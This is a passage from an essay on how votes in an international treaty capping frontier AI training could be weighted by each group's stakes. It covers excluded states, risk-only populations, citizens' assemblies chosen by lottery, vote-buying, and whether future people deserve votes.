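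Other measures of capability would also give a large majority of the votes to the United States and China, which have about a fifth of the world's people. Newsroom America also reports that the two countries used about 70% of the electricity that data centers consumed in 2024, and that three quarters of the researchers who published at a leading AI conference in 2025 worked for American or Chinese employers. In Epoch AI's figures for computing clusters in May 2025, the American share was about three quarters and the Chinese share was 15%.

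### What frontier states and other rich states could lose

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 helps show which of the example's numbers are plausible, but it can't confirm them. It seems reasonable that people in frontier states would lose the most from a cap. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, and participants in a successful launch might make outsized profits.

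The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or 2% of US GDP, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). If a cap cost Americans that much every year for ten years, each would lose about a fifth of one year's income on average. People usually value a year of life at more than a year's income, so most of a loss of 0.6 years of life would have to come from somewhere else, such as delayed cures or slower economic growth.

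Treating the two frontier states as one group also hides large differences between them. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to *US vs China*, a website that draws on Stanford University's AI Index. The site also reports that the best American models were only 2.7 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese ones in early 2026, so China may have more at stake than its private investment suggests.

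Suppose four of the 20 people in frontier states are American and 16 are Chinese, roughly their real proportions. If each American lost 1.4 years and each Chinese person lost 0.4, the average loss would still be 0.6 years. With a cap that removes 1 point, the four Americans would hold all of the frontier states' votes and the Chinese would have none. China's government would surely reject such a treaty, which is another reason to average over several forecasts.

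Epoch AI describes Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in supercomputing, as marginal in AI clusters. People in these countries would lose from a limit mainly as users of AI and, in some cases, as suppliers of equipment. They seem likely to lose somewhat less than people in the frontier states, though the loss would vary between a country that exports chipmaking tools and one that only buys AI services.

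### What developing states could gain or give up

A training cap would leave existing systems in use. Companies could still make them cheaper, and governments could still adapt them for local languages and clinics. Developing states would give up only the added benefits that more capable systems would have brought their people during the delay.

For medicine, that part may be small at first. Bostrom points out that new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then take more time to spread around the world. A drug that an AI system discovers in 2028 might not reach a rural clinic in Chad until well after a ten-year cap ended. This supports assigning developing members a smaller loss than rich ones, although their need is greater.

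Governments of developing countries often worry more about missing the chance to build an industry. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Mongolia's former president Nambaryn Enkhbayar said that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning" and argued that countries first need to be able to seize technological opportunities (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). This is a strong objection to rules that would burden small developers, but a weaker one to a cap set far above anything a Mongolian company could afford to train, unless the cap also kept the company from using better foreign systems.

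Countries could also lose investment. Kazakhstan benefits from both American and Chinese money but is in a "very precarious spot", according to Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026). If a cap slowed the construction of data centers, countries hoping to host them would lose jobs and revenue. Those losses would be concentrated in a few places, so using one figure for all developing members would give too few votes to Kazakhstan and too many to a country with no such projects.

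The stakes are very different if the cap would delay superintelligence that could stop aging. Suppose that, without the cap, companies would launch such a system now, with a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of giving each person 1,400 more years. The cap would remove the danger but delay the launch by ten years. At the constant death rate in Bostrom's simplest model, about 22% of people would die while waiting. Average life expectancy would be 1,260 years without the cap and about 1,100 with it.

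Everyone who expected to receive the treatments would then have a stake of about 160 years against the cap. Vote shares would again be close to population shares, but this time the cap would fail. Bostrom also considers people who care less about distant years, which would narrow the gap. The example's losses of less than a year make sense only if the cap delays more ordinary benefits, so a conference would have to decide which kind of delay it was voting on.

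### What excluded states lose

People in excluded states lose only 0.1 years in the example because they already have little access to frontier AI. If they had the same access as developing members, they would lose 0.3 years, and their share would fall from 27% to 11% at a 1-point reduction and rise from 3% to about 12% at a 0.1-point reduction. Excluding a country therefore gives its people more votes for a worthwhile cap and fewer against a nearly useless one. As with export controls, an earlier baseline would remove this effect.

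How much exclusion harms a country depends on whether it can find another supplier. Dhanani (2026), in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, finds that countries of the Global South have more choice as China, India and the Gulf states expand what they offer. But experts say it may be getting harder to choose freely between the US and China, according to AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026). If they are right, a country shut out by one side may have to accept the other side's terms.

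Other suppliers help much less under a worldwide cap, since it would bind them too. They matter more under a rule that reserves frontier training for certain countries. People in excluded states would then lose products, and their governments would have less bargaining power over prices, security and which languages the systems support.

### Who bears the risk without the benefit

There is no good count of the people who would bear the risk of frontier AI and get nothing from it. Roughly two billion people, a quarter of humanity, don't use the internet. That is far more than the 10 in 100 in the example, but some of them may still benefit from AI. It is entering schools, hospitals and government offices around the world, according to Newsroom America's summary of Vashistha's essay, so someone who never uses a chatbot might still get a faster diagnosis. A person with a phone, however, may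 benefit very little if the systems work badly in her language. Vashistha mentions gaps in both language coverage and training data.

Some risk-only people also live in frontier states. A retired farmworker in Mississippi with no internet connection and no regular doctor could gain less from the next generation of AI than an office worker in Nairobi. If stakes were set by national averages, the farmworker would have the same stake as an investor in California, and the US government would cast both their votes against the cap.

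The assumption that this group loses nothing from a cap matters when the danger is small. A cap that reduces the risk by 0.1 points is worth 0.04 years to each person, or about 15 days of life. If it also took away benefits worth just three weeks of life to a risk-only person, that person would be better off without it. With a 1-point reduction, the same loss would lower the person's net stake only from 0.4 to about 0.34 years. So if the danger is serious, the case for giving this group a large share of the votes doesn't depend on its members getting nothing from AI.

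### A vote on access to AI

The shares would be quite different if the vote were about access. Suppose the conference considers a rule requiring companies to sell medical and educational AI to every country at the same low price. Each person in frontier states and other rich members would lose 0.1 years' worth of benefits through lower profits and higher prices at home. Each person in developing members would gain 0.2 years' worth, and each person in excluded states would gain 0.4. The risk-only population would still be unable to use the systems. The table compares this vote with the vote on a cap that removes 1 point.

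| Group | Share in the vote on the cap | Share in the vote on access |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier states | 24% | 11% |
| Other rich members | 0 | 9% |
| Developing members | 24% | 46% |
| Excluded states | 27% | 34% |
| Risk-only population | 24% | 0 |

The access rule passes 80 to 20. Developing and excluded states have most of the votes because they have the most to gain, not because they are poor. The risk-only population has no votes, but a better rule could give it some. If the rule also paid for nurses to use the systems in clinics without internet access, and this was worth 0.5 years to each risk-only person, the group would have 22% of the votes. Its members would then no longer be risk-only, and they might have something to lose from the next training cap.

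Access can also create danger, since more people could misuse the systems. If the original rule raised the chance of a fatal catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, everyone would lose 0.04 years. The rule would still pass easily, but the risk-only population would now have about 2% of the votes and a reason to vote against it.

Negotiators might want to combine the access rule with the cap. Suppose the cap would remove only 0.6 points. It would then fail on its own, and adopting it would leave the 100 people 7.5 years worse off in total. The package would pass by 16.1 to 13.1, with developing states voting for it to get access and the risk-only population voting for it to get the cap. But it would make the 100 people only 3 years better off in total, compared with 10.5 years for the access rule alone. The conference would therefore do better to vote on the two proposals separately, unless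 the governments that must carry out the access rule would accept it only as part of a deal.

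## Who would cast the votes of excluded states, risk-only populations and future people

In the worked example, excluded states and the risk-only population together had about half the votes on a cap that removed 1 percentage point of risk. No existing treaty body would let them cast those votes. People not yet born had no votes, although extinction would prevent them from ever living.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey derive proportional power from a more basic principle: "All individuals should have their interests effectively represented in proportion to their stakes." A trustee votes for people who can't represent themselves, such as young children, and should be whoever is most likely to take correct account of their interests. Someone who is partly competent keeps part of their share of the votes, and the trustee casts the rest.

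A person can have different trustees for different decisions. Brighouse and Fleurbaey trust parents with a child's short-term interests but doubt that parents are especially good judges of the child's long-term political interests. On major political issues, they would spread children's votes equally over the whole electorate.

Dividing children's votes equally among the world's adults would take votes away from countries with young populations. Suppose two countries each have 10 million people with equal stakes, but children make up half of one population, roughly as in Chad, and 15% of the other, roughly as in Japan. If each country's adults cast its own children's votes, each country has half the votes. If the adults of both countries share all the children's votes equally, the younger country's share falls to 37%. A treaty should therefore keep children's votes in their own country.

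Most people in excluded states and risk-only populations are competent adults or their children. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's reasoning implies that the adults should cast their own votes, but they lack a procedure for doing so.

### Votes, shared seats and vetoes for excluded states

A treaty normally binds only the states that accept it, but its members can still hurt an excluded state by refusing to sell it chips. The excluded state can complain at the UN's AI Dialogue, which the UN presents as the first forum on AI where every country has a seat. But governments go there to discuss cooperation, not to vote on limits.

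Outsiders could vote on a limit without joining the body that administers it. Switzerland had a similar arrangement with the UN, which it didn't join until 2002. From 1948, it could vote when the General Assembly elected judges to the International Court of Justice. In return, it accepted the court's statute and paid part of its costs.

If an AI treaty copied this bargain, outsiders would have to promise to obey a limit before voting on it. A state that voted no and lost would then have to comply. Its people's stakes would have counted in the vote, and proportional say guarantees the losing side nothing more. But a state determined to refuse the limit would probably not make the promise, so its people would have no vote. Without this requirement, such a state could vote, lose and ignore the result, or even vote for strict limits on everyone else and then host the training itself.

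Excluded states could instead share a seat on the body's council. Their delegate could read documents, question inspectors and speak before members had made up their minds. But a shared seat can work against a state that opposes a limit. Suppose three excluded states have 12, 9 and 6 of a council's 100 votes, and only the one with 12 opposes the limit. The other 73 votes divide 40 to 33 against it. If the delegate can split the group's votes, the limit fails by 52 to 48. If the delegate must cast all 27 together, as on the IMF's board, it passes by 60 to 40, with the opposing state's 12 votes counted in favor.

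A veto would give that state far more power. If the veto blocked the limit for everyone, one small country could leave the whole world in danger or demand large concessions for its consent. If 20 excluded states had vetoes and each independently had a 95% chance of accepting a limit, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only 36%. A milder veto would exempt only the state that used it. This would do little harm if nobody could train frontier systems there, but foreign companies might build data centers in that state to escape the limit.

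Under proportional say, a state should be able to block a rule on its own only if its people have more than half of the total stake. That might be true of a rule that bars one country from frontier training, but it would almost never be true of a cap that protects everyone from a catastrophe. So a reasonable treaty would require an outside state's consent only for rules that single it out, and give it an ordinary vote on the rest.

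### When a government votes against its own people's interests

Votes for excluded states would help only some of the risk-only population, since its members live in many countries. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, calls such groups latent constituencies, meaning that the same decisions affect all their members but no institution answers to them. Warren thinks people should create one.

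If governments cast the votes of risk-only people, they may cast them against those people's interests. In the worked example, a cap that removes 0.9 points of risk passes by 9.9 votes to 5.4, and the ten risk-only people have 3.6 of the votes in favor. The governments of frontier states and other rich states oppose the cap. If seven of the ten live in those states, their governments would cast 2.5 of the 3.6 votes against the cap, and it would fail by 7.9 to 7.4.

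There is some evidence that governments and their people disagree about AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. They chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first.

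This preference was weaker among respondents with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs, the kind of people who usually represent a country at a conference. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach fits public preferences worst, including those of Americans. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a separate poll in which 63% of Americans favored pausing AI development and data center construction so that safeguards could be put in place.

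The seven-country survey asked about AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, but not about training limits. The preference for safety was modest in India and not statistically significant in China. The survey company, Dynata, recruits mainly online, so it probably missed many of the people least likely to benefit from AI.

An elected world assembly would let risk-only people in different countries support the same candidates. The European Parliament does this to some extent for 27 countries. But a global election would need fair voting in places that don't have it now, and candidates would struggle to reach people without internet access. AI companies could also spend heavily on campaigns.

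Choosing an assembly's members by lottery avoids campaigns, and it can reflect stakes without giving any member more than one vote. The risk-only population in the example is 10% of the people but has 24% of the stakes in a cap that removes 1 point, so an assembly of 100 could reserve 24 places for them. People may find unequal chances of selection less insulting than unequal votes. Officials would still have to decide who belonged to the group.

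If a lottery filled the 100 places with none reserved, a group with 10% of the population would have about a 6% chance of getting five or fewer. The smallest countries would almost always get none. For example, a lottery for 105 places would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of choosing anyone from Tuvalu.

### Two worldwide citizens' assemblies

Organizers have tried such a lottery twice, both times on climate change. In the first assembly, held online in 2021, 100 people from 49 countries discussed the climate and ecological crisis over 11 weeks (Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues, 2025, *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence*). An algorithm picked 100 points on the globe, with more points where more people lived. It used NASA data on population density, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). Local organizations then helped find one participant for each point. The organizers wanted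 the group to resemble the world's population in age, gender, education and attitudes to climate change.

The participants heard from experts and wrote a declaration, which the organizers presented at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. The UN secretary-general praised the assembly, but neither the conference nor any government formally endorsed its recommendations. About 70% of participants who answered the first survey expected the assembly to make at least a considerable difference. After the conference, the figure was just over 50%.

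Conway-Lamb and colleagues trace this weak influence partly to the organizers' wish for independence. To keep powerful institutions from taking over the assembly, the organizers did not actively seek the UN climate body's formal endorsement, so nobody had promised to respond. They also announced the declaration on the conference's first day, when much of the negotiating was already over. An assembly on AI limits would face the same difficulty, because frontier states might ignore it unless it had real power, in which case they might try to control it.

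The second assembly, on food and climate, met online for 42 hours from January to March 2026. Its 105 members came from more than 60 countries. According to the Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly*, everyone in the world had a nearly equal chance of selection, subject to limits on the number from each country and region. People in the countries most vulnerable to climate change had a slightly higher chance, which is a rough weighting by stakes.

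The assembly's members agreed on 22 recommendations, each with at least 85% support, according to Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026). Support for protecting forests while phasing down industrial animal farming shifted by 29 percentage points during the discussions. The account is favorable, as its author works for a foundation behind the assembly. He admits, however, that governments may still ignore the results.

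This assembly had closer ties to governments than the first. A coalition that includes Brazil, which held the presidency of the previous UN climate conference, supports feeding the assembly's proposals into the UN climate process. The organizers also shared the proposals with policymakers and journalists at London Climate Action Week in June, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective*. In January, DeSmog's *As the UN General Assembly Turns 80* (2026) reported that discussions on AI would follow later in the year.

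The two assemblies suggest that randomly chosen people from very different countries can discuss a complicated subject and agree on proposals, but they don't show that governments will act on them. An assembly representing risk-only populations would therefore need a defined power, such as casting those populations' share of the votes on a limit or approving any decision to loosen one. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests other tasks, including setting bounds in advance for officials who must act quickly in an emergency and reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately.

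In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Landemore proposes a much larger process in three stages. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. People would then discuss the results online, with AI systems facilitating. Finally, local and national assemblies would send their conclusions to a global assembly, ideally convened by the UN. The global assembly's text would not bind states, but Landemore hopes it would gain authority over time, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

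The chatbot stage would miss most of the risk-only population and give AI companies control over the questions. Landemore accepts that its results would have limited legitimacy and expects the later stages to correct them. But those stages are the slowest, so they would be dropped first if time ran short. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), a later essay by Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, calls for a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. That would suit risk-only populations better, provided the lottery used to select members reached people who don't use AI.

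Seats for civil society would be quicker to set up. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria gives three of its 20 voting board seats to nongovernmental organizations and people affected by the diseases. Such groups can follow negotiations for years and develop expertise that members of an assembly that meets only briefly can't. But *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) describes global civil society as demographically unrepresentative and dominated by organizations from the Global North. A group in London could be speaking for farmers in Chad who had never heard of it. These organizations seem better suited to advising an assembly and checking whether governments keep their promises than to casting other people's votes.

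### Buying the votes of poor states

Giving poor states more votes would increase rich states' incentive to buy those votes. Some of the best evidence comes from the UN Security Council, whose elected members serve two-year terms. In 2006, the economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that when a developing country joins the council, its American aid rises by 59% on average and its UN aid by 8%. The typical country received about $16 million a year more from the United States, and about $45 million more in years when the council had especially important decisions to make. Aid fell again when the country left, so need alone can't easily explain the increase.

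States can also lose aid over how they vote. After Yemen voted in 1990 against authorizing force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, the United States cut about $70 million in aid. The aid figures suggest that the United States thought the votes were worth paying for, but they don't prove that money changed particular votes, since some governments may have agreed with Washington anyway.

The money may do little for the people whose votes a government sells. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith reported in 2010 that the economies of countries elected to the council shrank by 3.5% over four years relative to those of countries not elected. The elected countries also became less democratic. One plausible explanation is that the aid helps leaders stay in power without serving their people.

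A buyer may be able to pay less for votes than they are worth to the states casting them. Suppose five poor states vote on whether to keep a training cap, and losing it would cost each the equivalent of $100 million. A frontier state offers each $1 million to vote against the cap, or $101 million if that state's vote decides the result. Each state is then $1 million better off voting against the cap, whatever the others do. All five vote against it, so no single vote is decisive, and the frontier state pays $5 million for a decision that costs the five states $500 million. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó showed in 2007 how offers of this kind can give an outsider control of a committee at almost no cost.

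Large weights would make buying votes even easier, since one deal could deliver as many votes as ten smaller deals. A treaty could change who casts a poor country's votes instead of cutting them. For example, the government could cast half, and a national assembly chosen by lottery could cast the other half in secret. A buyer would then have to influence many people who held the job only briefly.

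### How many votes possible people would get

People who don't exist yet can't vote under any procedure, and they could far outnumber everyone else. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) cite a low estimate of 10^16 future people if humanity stays on Earth, which is more than a million for each person now alive. Another estimate, which includes people simulated on computers across the universe, is 10^58.

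Suppose extinction would prevent 10^16 lives of 70 years each. If nonexistence counts as zero years of life, a cap that permanently removes 1 percentage point of extinction risk is worth 0.7 years to each possible person, or 7 × 10^15 years in total. Using the worked example's figures, the 8.2 billion people now alive would have a total net stake of about 1.4 billion years, which would give them about one vote in every 5 million.

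Even if each possible life counted for only a millionth as much as an existing life, living people would have just 16% of the votes. If possible lives counted in full, the cap would pass if it reduced the chance of extinction by as little as 1 in 250 million, even though living people would lose more than 2.5 billion years of healthy life because of it.

A single trustee for possible people would decide every vote on extinction risk, and it isn't obvious how they should vote. Cremer and Kemp criticize a common definition of existential catastrophe under which a permanent failure to reach technological maturity counts, even if people live well on Earth for another billion years. A trustee who accepted that definition might support a ten-year cap but reject a permanent ban that most living people wanted.

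### Whether possible people have stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey's formula compares a person's well-being under two options, but someone who never exists has no well-being to compare. The calculation above counted nonexistence as zero well-being. The philosopher John Broome objects that existence can't be better for a person than nonexistence. If it were, nonexistence would have been worse for her, but there would have been nobody for it to be worse for. On this view, merely possible people have no stake in whether they come to exist. Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz reply that existence can be better than nonexistence for someone who exists, without it being true that she would have been worse off had she never existed.

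Denying that possible people have stakes has awkward results too. If a couple knew that any child they had would live in constant agony, most people would think the child's suffering was a reason not to have one. But if possible people have no stakes, it is hard to say whose stake that reason rests on. Some philosophers hold that a terrible life counts against creating someone but a good life doesn't count in favor, though they disagree about how to justify this asymmetry.

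Derek Parfit's non-identity problem also affects decisions that don't involve extinction. Suppose a treaty permanently reserved frontier AI for two countries and left Kenya poorer. Over time, the treaty would change when people met and had children, so the Kenyans of 2150 would be different people from those who would have lived without it. None of them would be worse off because of the treaty, since they would not exist without it. If only people who exist under both options have stakes, these Kenyans would have no stake in the treaty.

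A conference could avoid this result by comparing how well off Kenyans in 2150 would be under each option, whoever they turned out to be. This would count harm to future generations without giving votes to people who would never exist if humanity went extinct. It would still leave out the loss of humanity's future, which many people consider the worst part of extinction. But living people who care about that loss can vote to prevent it, whether or not possible people have stakes of their own.

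Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would consider possible lives morally equal to existing ones, and report that survey answers depend heavily on context and wording. They want the public to deliberate on such questions instead of leaving them to a small group of experts. A treaty that gave possible people a fixed number of votes would settle the question before the public could deliberate on it.

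### Letting the whole electorate represent the future

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would let the electorate as a whole represent future generations. They point out that only people who have no children and are too old to have any can be assumed to lack a direct genetic interest in the future. They also think that designing institutions as if voters had no moral concern for future people would be insulting and could be self-fulfilling.

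Dividing possible people's votes equally among all living people prevents a single trustee from controlling the result. But if possible people count in full, it also effectively turns proportional say back into one person, one vote. With 10^16 possible people, each living person would gain about 850,000 years' worth of votes on top of a personal stake of less than half a year, so everyone would have almost exactly the same number. In the worked example, the excluded states' share of the votes would fall from 27% to 15% and the risk-only population's from 24% to 10%, the same as their shares of the population.

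Future people would benefit only if voters thought about them. If everyone voted in their own interests, the cap in the example would pass only if it removed more than 0.75 points of risk, the same threshold as under equal voting. Many people care about their grandchildren, but that concern may not extend to people living thousands of years from now.

A guardian for future generations could make voters consider future people's interests without controlling a huge block of votes. Israel's parliament had a commissioner for this purpose from 2001 to 2006, who could ask for time to examine bills, but parliament didn't renew the post. In an AI treaty, a guardian could delay decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as a permanent ban or monopoly, and require a second vote after a public review. The treaty would have to make the office difficult to abolish, since future people could not defend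 it.
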